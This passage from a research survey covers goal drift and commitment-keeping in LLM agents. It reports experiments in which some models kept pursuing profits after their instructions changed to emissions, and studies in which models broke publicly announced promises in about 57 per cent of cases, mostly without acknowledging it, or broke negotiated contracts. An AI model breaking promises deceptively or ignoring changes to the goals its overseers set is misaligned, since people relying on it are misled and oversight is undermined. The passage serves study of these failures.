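Menon and colleagues also tested the opposite failure. After 15 quarters, they changed the goal in the agent's standing instructions from profits to emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude with extended reasoning, but Qwen3 and Claude without extended reasoning kept pursuing profits. The trades don't show whether these models missed the new instructions or saw them and continued anyway.

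In another test, the standing instructions asked for profits and the user's first message asked for lower emissions. Both GPT models always followed the standing instructions, while Gemini and Claude without extended reasoning usually followed the user. The researchers count following the user as a failure here, because standing instructions are supposed to take priority. In Zou and colleagues' tests, however, following the user's latest message was the right response. An agent therefore has to know who is entitled to revise its goal, as well as what the latest message asks for. How well a model prioritized standing instructions didn't predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3 ranked just behind the GPT models on priority but was among the most likely to inherit drift.

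Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most of the newer models recovered. The agent's goal was to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. A low drift score in this setting means the agent kept following a goal that many people would want it to question.

Results for particular models go out of date quickly, as the change between 2025 and 2026 shows, and stronger models than any named in these experiments have since come out. A good score on one test also may not carry over to a slightly different one, since the newer models tested had trouble with inherited records. Later work tries to catch drift as it happens. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a second agent to watch the first and correct it, because drift can build up from steps that each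 look sensible.

### Plans dropped unprompted and promises to others

A language-model agent might also abandon its plan without being asked to. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) concerns agents that drift from their commitments during long tasks. Dropping a plan doesn't by itself show that an agent's goal has changed, because the agent may have lost track of the plan.

Experiments on promises mostly keep the agent's goal fixed and give the agent a reason to cheat. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models in six simple games, where each player's action is announced publicly before the players choose in private. The models departed from the announced action in about 57 per cent of cases, and most models usually did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. Each game was played only once, so a broken promise couldn't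 damage the model's reputation in a later round. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents also broke contracts they had negotiated when this suited them. They did so less when prompts forbade it or gave them incentives based on repeated dealings, but often at a substantial loss to themselves.

An agent can fail to keep a promise without having changed its mind. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things they have no means of doing, which can happen when a model lacks information about which tools or memory it has. Under the definition of a probabilistic commitment, such an agent should not have made the promise.

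A revised goal raises a different problem when the agent has made a promise to a third party. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a meeting, and the agent promises a colleague the documents by noon. If the user then cancels the meeting, the colleague may still be relying on the documents for something else. On Munindar Singh's account, only the colleague can release the agent from that promise, but an agent that follows only its user's latest message will drop it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) concerns who is entitled to cancel a commitment in a group chat, and *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) concerns what an agent can salvage from its existing commitments when the user's request changes.
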